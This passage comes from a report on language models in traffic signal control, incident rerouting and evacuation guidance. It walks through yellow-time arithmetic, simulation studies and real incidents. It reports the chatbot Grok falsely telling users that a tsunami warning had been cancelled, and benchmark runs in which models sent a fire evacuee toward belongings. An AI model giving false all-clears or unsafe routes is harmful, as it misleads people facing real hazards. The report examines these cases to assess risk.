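The assumption of independence often fails because values in a plan share inputs. A model that misreads the speed limit, for example, may get every yellow time on that road wrong. Errors then cluster in fewer plans, with more mistakes in each. At 99 percent accuracy per value, plans with 40 values average 0.4 errors each, however those errors are distributed. The share of plans with an error can range from 1 percent, if all 40 values are right or wrong together, to 40 percent, if no plan has more than one error. An agency can find out what share of its own plans are faulty only by checking whole plans.

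The stricter jobs in Han and colleagues' study, a real counterpart to this example, had about 30 constraints each. If a design met each constraint independently 91 percent of the time, only about 6 percent of designs would meet all 30. The actual figure of 41.3 percent is higher partly because it counts only the hard constraints, and perhaps also because errors tended to fall in the same designs.

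A model that misinterprets one clause of a manual may also repeat the mistake at every junction where the clause applies. A reviewer who checks any of those junctions properly has a good chance of finding it, whereas an error at one junction in a hundred will usually escape a spot check. But if nobody catches the repeated mistake, it affects a whole city instead of one junction.

### From simulation to the street

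Benchmarks measure answers and designs, so they don't show what happens when a system acts on real traffic. Sabir and colleagues reviewed research published up to 3 August 2026, grouped it into 42 families of related studies, and graded each family on two separate scales.

The first scale describes what the system can do. At C0 (12 families), it interprets or predicts but takes no part in a decision. At C1 (eight), it gives advice that someone else carries out. At C2 (eight), it takes a limited action itself, such as changing a controller's settings. At C3 (14), the top grade, it also observes the result and adjusts its next decision.

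The second scale describes how realistic the testing was. Driving systems make up 17 of the 42 families, so the last column excludes them.

| Level | How researchers tested the system | All 42 families | The 25 not about driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | No test of the system on its task | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | On fixed data, such as past records or a set of questions | 21 | 14 |
| E2 | In a simulation that responds to its output | 20 | 11 |
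| E3 | In a controlled trial in the real world | 1 | 0 |
| E4 | In sustained routine use, with records of outcomes and incidents | 0 | 0 |

Driving is the only application that has reached a controlled real-world trial, with a system in which a model gave high-level instructions to a conventional controller. Published research on managing or designing roads has not gone beyond simulation.

Sabir and colleagues found no substantive evidence on robustness and failure, such as how a system copes with a broken sensor or a rare event, in any of the 42 families. They rated the evidence as partial in 28 and inadequate in 14. They also looked for full tests of how systems handle missing or conflicting information and found none. This is a serious gap for traffic management, where a camera may show an open lane while the operator's log lists it as closed.

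Many of the studies cannot show whether the language model itself improved the result. In the four families on signal control and public operations, none of the comparisons properly isolated the model's contribution. Sabir and colleagues propose testing the conventional system alone, the language model alone, the two together, and the two together with independent safety checks, all on the same traffic. That would show an agency how much each part adds, including the safety checks.

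The grades involve some judgement. Sabir and colleagues assigned them in a single process with help from AI, and no second team coded the studies independently. When they graded the families again with the earlier labels hidden, they gave the same capability grade to 40 of the 42 families and the same testing grade to 37. They reviewed the differences and changed none of the final testing grades.

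The bottom row of the table, E4, is empty even though Shanghai and California already have systems in service. One reason is that the review relied on public reports in English and probably missed many evaluations by private companies. The other is that E4 requires, besides time in service, published results over a long period, continuous monitoring, records of incidents or staff interventions, and evidence from audits. Neither Shanghai nor California has published all of this.

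Agencies and suppliers may well have better evidence than they publish. A prospective buyer can ask them how often staff corrected the output, what the system did when a sensor failed, and how many times someone had to switch back to manual control.

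## What can go wrong when a model sets traffic signals?

The most obvious failure is a green light for two streams of traffic that cross each other. American signal cabinets contain separate hardware that detects this within about half a second, whether a person or a model set the timings. Timing errors are harder to catch. The equipment can work normally while a yellow light is too short for the speed of the road, or a pedestrian signal is too short for the road's width.

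### What the conflict monitor can stop

The controller is a computer in the roadside cabinet that carries out the timing plan. FHWA, the American federal highway agency, defines the controller unit as the part of the equipment that selects and times the signal displays. A separate device in the same cabinet, the conflict monitor, detects conflicting or improper signals and wrong voltages.

Even a model that controls the signals directly normally cannot change the monitor, which a technician sets up separately. The monitor also responds to the lamps' electrical supply, so a persuasive explanation from the model does not affect it.

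The technician enters which movements may have a green light at the same time, and the monitor measures the voltage on each set of lamps. The monitor in Reno A & E's *Model 2018E Operations Manual* (2020), built to California's specification, has 18 channels for this. A City of Winnipeg specification sets the threshold for detecting a conflict at 15 to 25 volts lasting 200 to 250 milliseconds, and gives California's time limits as 200 and 500 milliseconds.

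When the monitor detects a conflict, it switches the junction to flashing operation. Caltrans (2026) requires every signal to have a manual switch and an independent flasher for this, running at 50 to 60 flashes a minute. In Florida, according to FDOT's *TEM Chapter 3* (2018), drivers then see either flashing red or a mixture of flashing red and yellow. This prevents the worst collisions, but drivers have to take turns at a junction that may be very busy.

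Some monitors also check how long signals last. EDI's *SmartMonitor MMU2-16LE Series User manual* lists a minimum time for the yellow and another for the yellow plus the red that follows, and either check can be turned off. If a model's plan contained a one-second yellow, such a monitor would switch the junction to flashing operation unless someone had disabled the check. A program that rejected the value before it reached the controller would also prevent the flashing.

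| Fault | Does the monitor react? |
|---|---|
| Green for two conflicting movements | Yes |
| Yellow below the monitor's fixed minimum | Yes, if the check is on |
| Yellow above that minimum but too short for the road | No, it has no data on speed or slope |
| Too little time for pedestrians to cross | No, it has no data on the width of the road |
| Poor coordination with the next junction | No, it covers one junction |
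| Railway pre-emption that clears the track too late | No, each display is normal in itself |

### A yellow light that passes the monitor but is too short

Traffic engineers commonly calculate the yellow time with this formula:

y = t + v / (2a + 2Gg)

Here y is the yellow time in seconds, t is the driver's reaction time, v is the approach speed in feet per second, and a is a comfortable braking rate in feet per second squared. G is the slope of the road as a decimal, positive uphill and negative downhill, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared.

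The formula follows from the choice a driver has to make when the light changes. On level ground, a car needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. A driver further away than that can brake comfortably, but a closer driver has to keep going and should reach the stop line before the light turns red. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the time needed to cover it, t + v/2a.

On a level road where drivers approach at 45 mph (66 feet per second), react in 1 second and brake at 10 feet per second squared, the yellow light should last 1 + 66/20 = 4.3 seconds. If a model wrongly uses 35 mph (51.3 feet per second), perhaps from an old drawing or the entry for the side road, it gets 1 + 51.3/20 = 3.6 seconds.

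A driver doing 45 mph needs about 284 feet to stop comfortably but covers only about 235 feet during a 3.6-second yellow light. A driver who is between those two distances from the stop line when the light turns yellow, a stretch of nearly 50 feet, can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line in time. Those who keep going enter the junction up to 0.7 seconds after the light has turned red.

The monitor is unlikely to reject 3.6 seconds, because its single fixed minimum also has to suit slow streets. The formula gives only 2.8 seconds at 25 mph, so a monitor set to reject 3.6 seconds would also reject correct plans all over the city.

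A short yellow doesn't necessarily cause a collision, because many junctions have an all-red interval, when every signal stays red for a second or two. But that time is meant for cars that entered legally at the last moment, and a short yellow uses up part of it in every cycle. With a 100-second cycle, that happens 864 times a day.

Other mistakes give equally plausible results. On a 4 percent downhill slope, the same 45 mph road needs 4.8 seconds, so a model that ignored the slope would give a time half a second too short. A model that put 45 into the formula without converting it to feet per second would get 3.25 seconds. An engineer who sees only the finished timing sheet has no reason to question any of these values. To check them, the engineer has to find out which speed and slope the model used, confirm both, using the posted limit or a speed survey for the speed, and redo the calculation.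 A spreadsheet can do the arithmetic, so the engineer's time is better spent on the inputs.

### Pedestrians and neighbouring junctions

The time a pedestrian needs is simpler to calculate. It is the width of the road divided by walking speed. A 60-foot road takes 15 seconds to cross at 4 feet per second, a speed American engineers long used as standard. Someone who walks at 3 feet per second needs 20 seconds. If the signal allows only 15, that person will still be 15 feet from the kerb, more than the width of a traffic lane, when the time runs out. A model could allow too little time by reproducing the speed from an old manual, or by using a width measured before the city added a turning lane.

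Poorly coordinated signals do less direct harm. Signals along a main road use offsets, the delays between the start of green at one junction and the next. At 30 mph, a group of cars takes about 23 seconds to cover 1,000 feet. If the model sets the offset for traffic going the other way, the group may arrive at a red light, and on a short block the queue can reach back into the previous junction. Drivers will complain about this error, so an agency is more likely to hear about it than about a yellow that is 0.7 seconds too short.

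Errors in minimum green times can be hard to notice. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* relates these times to drivers' expectations and to the time a queue needs to clear. A green that ends after three seconds may not trigger a conflict monitor, but it may end when a driver has only just started to move.

### Letting a language model choose each green

Researchers have also tried giving LLMs direct control of simulated signals. LLMLight, which Lai and colleagues published in 2023, is the best-known early example. In *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) compared LLMLight with HeraldLight, the successor they developed, and about two dozen other methods in one-hour simulations of road networks with 12 junctions in Jinan, 16 in Hangzhou and 196 in New York.

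HeraldLight starts with a conventional program that predicts the queues up to 40 seconds ahead and estimates how long each one needs to clear. The predictions go into a prompt for a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model then chooses one of four phases, meaning sets of movements that get a green together, and a green time of up to 40 seconds. The yellow always lasts three seconds and the all-red two, so the model cannot make the yellow-time error described above. (Three seconds would be too short for a 45 mph road in any case.)

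In one Jinan scenario, the average trip took 482 seconds under a fixed timing plan and 283 under max-pressure control, a simple rule that favours the movements with the longest queues. The average was 277 seconds under LLMLight, which used fixed 30-second phases, and 235 under HeraldLight. Trips were nearly as short, at 239 seconds, under DynamicLight, a learning system without a language model.

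Guo and colleagues report that HeraldLight cut travel time by an average of 20 percent against the best existing method. But in the five Jinan and Hangzhou scenarios, it beat DynamicLight by only 0.5 to 5.4 percent. If the comparison is the same throughout, nearly all of the average gain must come from New York. Vehicles also waited longer at junctions on average with HeraldLight than with DynamicLight in all five scenarios. In the busier Hangzhou scenario, the average wait was 120 seconds with HeraldLight and 54 with DynamicLight.

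None of the study's three measures (travel time, queue length and waiting time) captures safety. The simulations also leave out pedestrians, which may make the results look better than they should. In one New York scenario, most of HeraldLight's greens lasted less than 20 seconds, and the model could choose any green length above zero. Someone crossing a 60-foot road at 3 feet per second needs 20 seconds. A real controller would have to extend many of those greens, which would reduce the time saved.

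Guo and colleagues counted hallucinations, which they define as answers that are incoherent or repetitive, or that break a constraint. In the busier Hangzhou scenario, the small model alone produced 558 in 6,048 decisions, or 9.2 percent. They then had ChatGPT correct the bad answers and trained the small model further on the corrections. The full system produced nine hallucinations in 5,525 decisions, or 0.16 percent. At that rate, a junction that needs a decision every 30 seconds would still get about five bad answers a day.

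Ordinary software can catch most hallucinated answers, because they are garbled or break a written rule. The controller can then fall back on a default plan. The study doesn't classify a well-formed answer that gives the green to an empty road as a hallucination, and it doesn't count poor choices separately.

Performance depends heavily on the choice of model. In the first Jinan scenario, the average trip took 1,136 seconds with Hunyuan-Lite, one of the general-purpose models tested, compared with 584 seconds when signal phases were chosen at random. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B could not finish the busier Hangzhou scenario, even with the queue predictions.

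Speed is another difficulty. On one graphics card, HeraldLight took an average of 9.09 seconds to answer for a batch of about three junctions. A car at 45 mph travels 600 feet in that time. The model could calculate the next phase during the current green, but its traffic data would be about nine seconds old by the time it answered. Guo and colleagues do not say whether their simulator paused the traffic while the model computed. Newer hardware and models may well be faster.

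### Letting it adjust a conventional controller

In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) gave an LLM a smaller role. A conventional controller ran the signals at one simulated junction, and the LLM only changed some of the controller's parameters after an incident, when a police officer might otherwise direct traffic by hand. Miovision's retiming product also leaves the timings to a conventional program.

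One of the two controllers they tested uses the max-pressure rule. It gives each phase a score and serves the phase with the highest:

score = Σ c × w

The sum covers the movements that the phase serves. The pressure, w, can be the queue before the junction minus the queue after it. The weight, c, represents how quickly traffic can leave the lane. Engineers normally set the weights once and don't change them.

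This rule fails when a crash blocks a lane. Suppose 20 cars are queuing in the blocked lane and 12 in an open one. With both weights at 1, the controller gives the green to the blocked lane, where nobody can move. Halving the blocked lane's weight lowers its score to 10, so the open lane gets the green. But once the blocked queue grows to 30 cars, its score is 15 and it gets the green again. The correct weight is zero, which keeps the blocked lane's score at zero however long its queue grows.

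In one example with a lane closed for roadworks, the LLM on its own left the weight at 0.5, or at 0.7 without step-by-step instructions. When Wei and colleagues gave it relevant reports of earlier incidents, it set the weight to zero. Their database held only six reports, three on crashes and three on roadworks.

They then compared the results in hour-long simulations of a morning peak, using DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, both now old models. In heavy traffic, with a crash completely blocking one approach, the average delay under the max-pressure controller was 306 seconds. The LLM reduced this to 263 seconds, and the LLM with past reports reduced it by 24 percent, to 232. With roadworks, the delay fell less, from 140 seconds to 135. In moderate traffic with the other controller, which plans ahead using a model of the traffic, the LLM without past reports sometimes made roadworks delays worse,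 increasing them from 55 seconds to 60.

The other two incidents were an ambulance and an elderly pedestrian, and the database had no reports on either. Pedestrians normally walked at 1.3 metres per second in the simulation, and Wei and colleagues set a minimum green of 30 seconds to suit that speed. The elderly pedestrians walked at 0.7 metres per second, so they covered 21 metres in 30 seconds instead of the usual 39. The table shows how many of them finished crossing during the green.

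| System | Max-pressure: DeepSeek-V3 / GPT-4o | Planning controller: DeepSeek-V3 / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 30% | 19% |
| With a simply prompted LLM | 4% / 16% | 23% / 28% |
| Full system, first encounter | 84% / 98% | 40% / 86% |
| Full system, second encounter | 99% / 99% | 83% / 97% |

The top row is a good argument for using an LLM here, since the conventional controllers left most elderly people in the road when the green ended. The second row is the clearest evidence of danger in either study. With the max-pressure controller, a simple prompt made already bad results much worse. Nothing in that row would have tripped a conflict monitor, because the controller was still showing a legal sequence of lights.

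The improvement between the last two rows comes from a second LLM call, which checks whether the first one picked the right lanes and changed them by a sensible amount. The system stores the result and uses it the next time a similar incident occurs. In the algorithm as Wei and colleagues present it, the new values go to the controller even if the check finds a problem. As a result, with DeepSeek-V3 and the planning controller, 60 percent of elderly pedestrians failed to finish crossing the first time the system encountered the incident. The system therefore has to learn in simulation before it is used on a street with real pedestrians.

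The ambulance results follow the same pattern. In heavy traffic, the max-pressure controller alone delayed ambulances by an average of 98 seconds. The full system with GPT-4o still delayed them by an average of 71 seconds at the first encounter, but by only 6 at the second.

Wei and colleagues also assume that the system receives a correct description of each incident. If a report named the west approach when the crash was on the east, the model could set the weights of open lanes to zero. Queues in those lanes could then grow without ever getting a green light, unless another rule in the controller guaranteed them a turn. The checking model reads the same report, so it would probably miss the mistake. A similar problem could arise if nobody reported that the crash had been cleared.

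### Is direct control more dangerous?

The two studies differ in more than the model's level of authority.

| | HeraldLight | Virtual Traffic Police |
|---|---|---|
| What the LLM sets | The next phase and its green time | The weight of each lane |
| What it cannot change | 3-second yellow, 2-second all-red | 3-second yellow, minimum and maximum green |
| Time per answer | 9.09 seconds for about three junctions | Not measured |
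| Simulated setting | Networks of 12 to 196 junctions | One junction, four kinds of incident |
| Likely failures | Invalid answers, greens too short for pedestrians | Wrong lane, wrong weight, out-of-date incident report |
| Safety measure | None | Elderly pedestrians who finished crossing |

Wei and colleagues argue that LLMs are too slow and too prone to hallucination to control signals directly. Their concern about speed is reasonable, since a phase change can require a response in under a second. They do not report how long their own model took, but it has more time to respond because the conventional controller keeps running while the model works.

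A model that picks signal phases directly can be safer in one respect than one that only drafts timing sheets, provided independent software enforces minimum greens and pedestrian times. When the clearance intervals are fixed and a conflict monitor is working, a bad choice of phase will usually just delay drivers, and the next decision can correct it within a minute. If an engineer approves a drafted plan with too short a yellow, however, the error may stay in place for years.

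HeraldLight also adapted well. When Guo and colleagues trained it on one scenario and tested it on another, average travel time usually changed by less than a second. They also simulated extreme weather by cutting top speed and braking by 30 percent and acceleration by half. Trips took much longer under all three methods they compared, but HeraldLight's were still the shortest in every scenario. That test was limited because, under the yellow formula, the required yellow stays the same when speed and braking fall by the same proportion. If drivers kept doing 45 mph on a wet road where they could brake at only 7 feet per second squared, they would need a yellow of 5.7 seconds.

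These experiments give the LLM little to do that another program could not, which weakens the case for letting it set signals. HeraldLight's prompt contains numerical data on queues and predicted arrivals, and DynamicLight achieves almost the same travel times from such data without a language model. Wei and colleagues instead have the LLM interpret reports of a crash or a slow pedestrian, and leave the signals to a conventional controller. The evidence so far favours this division of labour, which Sabir and colleagues also recommend, although one simulated junction is weak support for it.

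### Fox River Grove: two systems that did not fit together

Badly timed traffic signals can contribute to deaths even when no AI is involved. On 25 October 1995, a commuter train hit the back of a school bus at a level crossing in Fox River Grove, Illinois, killing seven of the bus's 35 passengers and injuring 24. The main source is *Collision of Northeast Illinois Regional Commuter Railroad Corporation (METRA) Train* (1996), the official report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

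The bus had crossed the tracks and stopped at a red light on the far side, with about three feet of it still in the path of the train. It was just over 38 feet long, and there were only about 20 feet between the crossing gate and the stop line. The state had widened the main road six years earlier, which took up much of the space where vehicles wait.

The signals had pre-emption to deal with this. When the railway equipment detected a train, it sent a message to the traffic signal, which was supposed to give the side road a green so that vehicles could get off the tracks. Before October 1994, the change to green normally took 6 seconds, with 4.5 seconds of yellow for the main road and 1.5 seconds of all-red. The state then installed new controllers to coordinate three junctions. On weekdays the new program automatically included a pedestrian phase across the side road, and pre-emption had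 to wait for the 12-second pedestrian clearance to finish.

12 + 4.5 + 1.5 = 18 seconds

Federal rules required the railway to give at least 20 seconds of warning, which left as little as 2 seconds of green before a train arrived. The NTSB estimated that the bus had 2 to 6 seconds. An average driver takes about 2.6 seconds to notice and react to a light change, and the bus needed another 1.8 seconds to move clear, for a total of about 4.4 seconds. Shouting passengers had also drawn the driver's attention to the back of the bus.

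Each part followed its own specification. The 12 seconds came from the width of the side road and a walking speed of 4 feet per second, as the national manual then prescribed. The railway gave at least 20 seconds of warning in every test after the crash. Residents and police had complained about the signals for months. The state's contractor had inspected them repeatedly and found them operating as programmed, but the program was wrong, and nobody had timed the green with a 70 mph train approaching.

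The state and the railway also used the same words for different things. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter to the state transport department, identifies "warning time" as the most misunderstood term. State staff had seen figures of 25 and 30 seconds in the railway's documents and took them as minimums, but they were equipment settings. A train at 70 mph took 30 seconds to cover the 3,080 feet of track that the equipment monitored. The equipment took 4 of those seconds to measure the train's speed and another 0.8 to start the warning lights, so even the 30-second setting gave only about 25 seconds of warning. Two weeks before the crash, the railway reduced the setting to 25 seconds without telling the state, which shortened the warning for a train at that speed by about one more second.

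A language model asked to coordinate the three junctions today could make the same mistake, especially if its documents included a railway drawing that specified 25 seconds. Subtracting 18 from 25 leaves 7 seconds, which looks like enough for the bus. A good model might catch the error if someone asked it to compare the two systems. Either way, the engineer needs written confirmation of the railway's guaranteed minimum and a test with the fastest train on the line.

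According to the event log, the conflict monitor put the signals into flashing operation that morning, but only around two minutes after the controller recorded the train's approach. State officials thought an electrical fault from the bus hitting a signal post might have triggered the flashing. The investigators concluded that the signal hardware worked as intended.

Changing one line of the program could have fixed the problem. The national manual already allowed engineers to shorten the pedestrian clearance when a train was coming, and a later survey counted only four pedestrians on that crossing in 12 hours. Without the 12 seconds of pedestrian clearance, the side road would have had a green light at least 14 seconds before the train arrived.

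## How could a rerouting error spread into an emergency?

A wrong diversion can spread further than a wrong signal timing, which affects one junction, or a few, until somebody corrects it. Diverted drivers have to use other roads, and if they fill one that fire engines use, a mistake about a closed lane can delay help for people who were never near that lane.

### Six steps from a wrong report to a full road

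Suppose a lorry overturns on a ring road at half past four and blocks the northbound side, but the caller who reports it says southbound. An LLM in the traffic management centre turns the call into an incident record and drafts a diversion onto a parallel road.

| Step | How the error travels | What could stop it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | The caller names the wrong side of the road | A camera image or a second caller | The operator, or police at the scene |
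| 2. Interpretation | The model records a southbound closure | Detector data showing southbound traffic at normal speed | An operator who compares the record with live speeds |
| 3. Detour plan | The model sends southbound traffic to the parallel road | A capacity calculation, and a map of fire stations and low bridges | An operator or engineer who knows the road |
| 4. Signs and feeds | Message signs and navigation apps repeat the closure | Human approval before publication, and an expiry time after it | Staff at a neighbouring agency or a navigation company |
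| 5. Drivers' response | Drivers leave an open road and fill a smaller one | A quick correction on signs and in apps | Drivers who stayed on the ring road, or a fire crew that cannot get out |
| 6. New data | The quiet ring road looks closed, and the full road looks like a second incident | A record of current diversions, supplied along with the data | An operator who checks a camera before extending the closure |

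The mistake diverts southbound drivers from the ring road even though their side is open, while northbound drivers, who have had no warning, may reach the back of a stationary queue at full speed.

The error is easiest to catch at the second step. If southbound traffic is moving at 60 mph, no lorry is blocking it. This evidence weakens once the signs have diverted most drivers, because southbound traffic thins out much as it would after a real closure. A model that receives the new counts without being told that its own diversion caused them may extend the closure. Some drivers will ignore the signs, though, and a simple program can check whether a few cars are still passing at full speed, which would show that the road is open.

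Checking that a message is well formed would not help. In one test that Li and colleagues review, a system turned highway images into standardised warnings for vehicles. It was good at producing a valid message format but weak at identifying lane status. A second model working from the same incident ticket would not be much protection either. The remaining check is the operator, who is busy with a crash and may accept the draft without looking closely.

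People who notice the error also need a way to correct it. For more than half a day on 10 March 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed a stretch of Germany's A3 motorway as closed, according to the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*. Many drivers left the motorway and filled the city's streets at rush hour. Andreas Kowol, the head of the city's transport department, complained that Google should have fixed the map within minutes. Drivers on the A3 could see that it was open, but the city had to wait for a private company to change the map. The press release gives no cause for the error and does not mention a delayed ambulance or fire engine.

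A larger error of this kind hit Germany on 29 May 2025, a public holiday. Google Maps showed closures around Hamburg, Berlin, Frankfurt and other cities, which police in several places could not confirm, according to CarSifu's *Google Maps causes 'chaos' in Germany by falsely reporting motorways closed*. Drivers looking for other routes caused jams. The problem lasted a few hours and its cause was unclear, as Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country were closed* (2025) reported. Drivers could have discovered the error by opening a second app, which is the advice in Government Technology's *Why did Google Maps falsely say most of the German autobahns were closed?*

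Nobody has shown that generative AI caused either of these errors. It may get harder to tell whether AI caused such errors, because Google is adding its Gemini models to Maps. Google also says the map gets more than 100 million updates a day, far too many for people to check one by one.

### How fast the queue grows

Suppose the ring road diversion sends 1,200 vehicles an hour onto the parallel road, which has room for only 400 more. The other 800 an hour have to wait. After 15 minutes, the queue is

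(1,200 − 400) × 15/60 = 200 vehicles

Two hundred vehicles in one lane, at 25 feet each including the gaps, take up 5,000 feet, nearly a mile. The queue lengthens by about 330 feet a minute, so it would reach a fire station half a mile behind the bottleneck in eight minutes. The crew may have signal pre-emption to turn the next light green, but that does not help if the road beyond it is full.

The queue also lasts longer than the mistake. If drivers need five minutes to get from the sign to the bottleneck, 100 more are already on their way when the operator corrects the sign. The queue keeps growing for those five minutes and peaks at about 267 vehicles, or a mile and a quarter long. With spare capacity for 400 vehicles an hour, it then takes 40 minutes to clear, so a sign that was wrong for 20 minutes congests the road for an hour.

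The length of the queue depends heavily on how many drivers follow the diversion. If only half as many divert, or 600 an hour, the excess falls from 800 an hour to 200, and the queue after 15 minutes falls from 200 vehicles to 50. An agency can therefore avoid most of the queue by posting diversion signs for only some destinations or by splitting the traffic between two roads.

A spreadsheet can do this calculation before anyone publishes the diversion. It is harder to know whether the road has room for 400. That figure depends on the traffic already there, and it would be wrong if a crew had closed a lane that morning and nobody had entered the closure in the database.

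### The picture of a broken bridge in Lancaster

In December 2025, a false report stopped trains in north-west England. A 3.3-magnitude earthquake shook the area on the evening of 3 December. A picture then spread on social media that appeared to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the track, learned of the picture at about 12.30 am, according to LBC, and stopped trains across the bridge while staff inspected it. They found no damage, and the line fully reopened at around 2 am. *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (1News, 2025) reported that the stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services. The disruption affected trains as far away as Scotland.

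The picture was probably made with AI, but its origin is uncertain. Two weeks later, the law firm CMS still described it as unverified in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025). However, the rail minister, Lord Hendy, called it AI-generated in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). He said Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Staff slow or stop the trains and send someone to inspect. Meanwhile, they compare the report with information from drivers, cameras and structural sensors.

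Generative AI may have supplied the false report that began this chain of events, but it had no part in the decision to stop the trains. Assessments collected in OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025) differ on whether that counts as an AI incident. One treats the image as pivotal, while the other attributes the harm to the hoax and notes that AI helped to detect it.

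Stopping the trains was the right decision on the evidence available at half past midnight. The earthquake made the damage plausible, and a 90-minute delay is minor compared with a train crossing a broken bridge. A railway also has an advantage over a road network, because a stopped train is usually safe and one organisation controls the line. A highway agency that closes a road has to send the traffic elsewhere. If such hoaxes become common, the greater danger may be that staff start to doubt true reports.

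### Errors that send people into danger

In Lancaster and in Germany, people avoided something that was safe. The opposite error, a false all-clear, leads people into a hazard or keeps them in one. It is also harder to discover because it may look right until the hazard arrives, whereas anyone who drives past a false closure can see that the road is open.

The clearest case involving generative AI happened in Hawaii on 29 July 2025. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia at 1.25 pm Hawaii time. By 2.43 pm, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had issued a statewide warning, with waves of 3 to 10 feet expected in exposed harbours (Businger, 2025). While the warning was in force, the chatbot Grok repeatedly gave X users the false answer that officials had cancelled it, and cited sources incorrectly, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025).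 Users complained of similar errors in Google's AI search summaries. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, adds that AI-generated videos of giant waves drew millions of views the same evening, so false alarms were circulating alongside the false all-clear.

Big waves did not overwhelm Hawaii that day, which limited the harm from believing the chatbot. But many Hilo residents complained about bottlenecks during the evacuation, according to SAN's *Officials, experts grapple with how to improve tsunami warning issues in July*. Someone who stayed at home because of Grok's answer and then learned the truth would have left late, behind the people already stuck in that traffic.

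The other documented cases involve ordinary navigation software. During the Los Angeles wildfires of December 2017, apps sent drivers towards streets that officials were evacuating. AI Incident Database's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) explains that Waze moves drivers from congested routes to quieter streets, and some streets were quiet because the residents had fled. City councilman Paul Koretz described the same cause in a motion reported by MyNewsLA. Officials at closed roads had to turn cars back, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) recorded that police warned drivers not to rely on the apps near the fire.

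The software contained no language model, and its traffic data may have been accurate. It went wrong because it treated an empty street as a good route. An LLM given only traffic counts could make the same mistake, but one also given the evacuation order might avoid it, which is an argument for using LLMs in emergencies.

Map errors have also stranded people far from any traffic. Two German tourists spent a week in remote Australian wilderness after Google Maps sent them down a closed dirt road, according to OECD's *Google Maps Error Strands Tourists in Australian Wilderness for a Week* (2024). On Mount Fromme, near Vancouver, rescuers had to help a hiker who followed a trail that existed only on the map, according to OECD's *Google Maps AI Error Endangers Hiker on Mount Fromme* (2023). The OECD lists both as AI incidents because Google uses AI in its maps, but neither entry attributes the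 error to a generative model.

None of these cases involves a generative system run by a transport agency. That is weak reassurance, because few agencies use such systems for diversions and those that do have not published incident records.

### Would a model send people to the exit?

Researchers can test for dangerous advice before a fire happens. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a set of navigation tasks and ran each task 100 times per model. In some tasks, the model had to draw a route around obstacles on a map made of typed characters. Others described a situation in words. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

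| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard map, everything known | 100 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map whose goal lies beyond unknown squares | 93 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final direction after a list of turns, medium difficulty | 82 | 100 | 72 | 66 | 12 |
| Fire in a building, simple prompt | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fire in a building, with a competing goal | 100 | 67 | 100 | 98 | 46 |

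In the fire tasks, the model chose among four directions, each with a short description. In the harder prompt, the user's important thesis materials were also in the lab. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the user towards the documents in 32 runs, and in one run to a server room that the scenario never mentioned. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit every time. An agency that has tested one version of a model therefore can't assume the next will be at least as safe.

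The unknown squares resemble roads whose condition nobody has confirmed. A model could assume they were passable or answer that no route existed without them. GPT-5 gave the second answer in 27 of its 100 runs on that map. Some of its seven failures included prohibited diagonal moves, which on a road would be like sending a car across a central barrier.

These percentages do not apply to road evacuations today. The fire tasks were multiple-choice questions about a building, and the models all date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released much stronger ones. Repeating one prompt 100 times measures how consistently a model answers that prompt, but gives little indication of how it would handle 100 different fires. The competing goal is realistic, however, because people leaving a wildfire often want to collect a relative or a pet first.

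### Planning a wildfire evacuation

*Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a phone app that lets users add such stops. An LLM talks to users in their own language, but a separate routing program computes the path. The program receives the outlines of fires and evacuation areas as shapes that no route may cross. If it cannot reach a shelter through the extra stop, it drops the stop and tells the user. If it finds no safe route at all, the app tells the user to call 911.

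Given the outline of a fire in Colorado, the program consistently produced routes that avoided the burning area, while commercial routing services returned routes through areas that the requests had excluded. This is good evidence that the LLM should not choose the route itself. But Kulkarni and colleagues report only qualitative observations, with no error rate and no trial in a real evacuation.

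The guarantee also covers only the shapes that the program receives, so it does not account for a fallen tree that nobody has reported, or for a full shelter, since live shelter data is left for future work. The program looks for the shortest safe route for each user, so it could send a whole neighbourhood down the same road and create the queue in the earlier example. Kulkarni and colleagues also do not explain how the program routes someone who is already inside an evacuation area, which it treats as off limits.

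Road data can go out of date quickly. *Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling For Wildfire Evacuation* (2026) reconstructs the roads of Lahaina, Hawaii, during the 2023 fire. At about 1.25 pm, fallen power lines removed Papalaua Street from the network. At about 2.21 pm, metal roofs blew onto Lahainaluna Road and made part of it unusable. A map that was correct at one o'clock would have been wrong about two routes by half past two. The later versions of the network include a dirt road missing from the afternoon's base map. A resident might know about such a road even when it is not in a routing program's data.

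Connecting a model to live data helps with some of this. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested 35 LLMs on wildfire tasks, six of them in most detail. Each of the six answered at most 16 percent of the database questions correctly without access to the database, and at least 88.5 percent with a tool to search it. On other tasks, though, extra data made the answers worse, and simple rules and small trained models were hard to beat. An emergency manager also cannot count on callers to use the test's wording, and rewording a question about fire danger changed which model performed best, although that comparison used single runs.

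### Drafting a response to a highway incident

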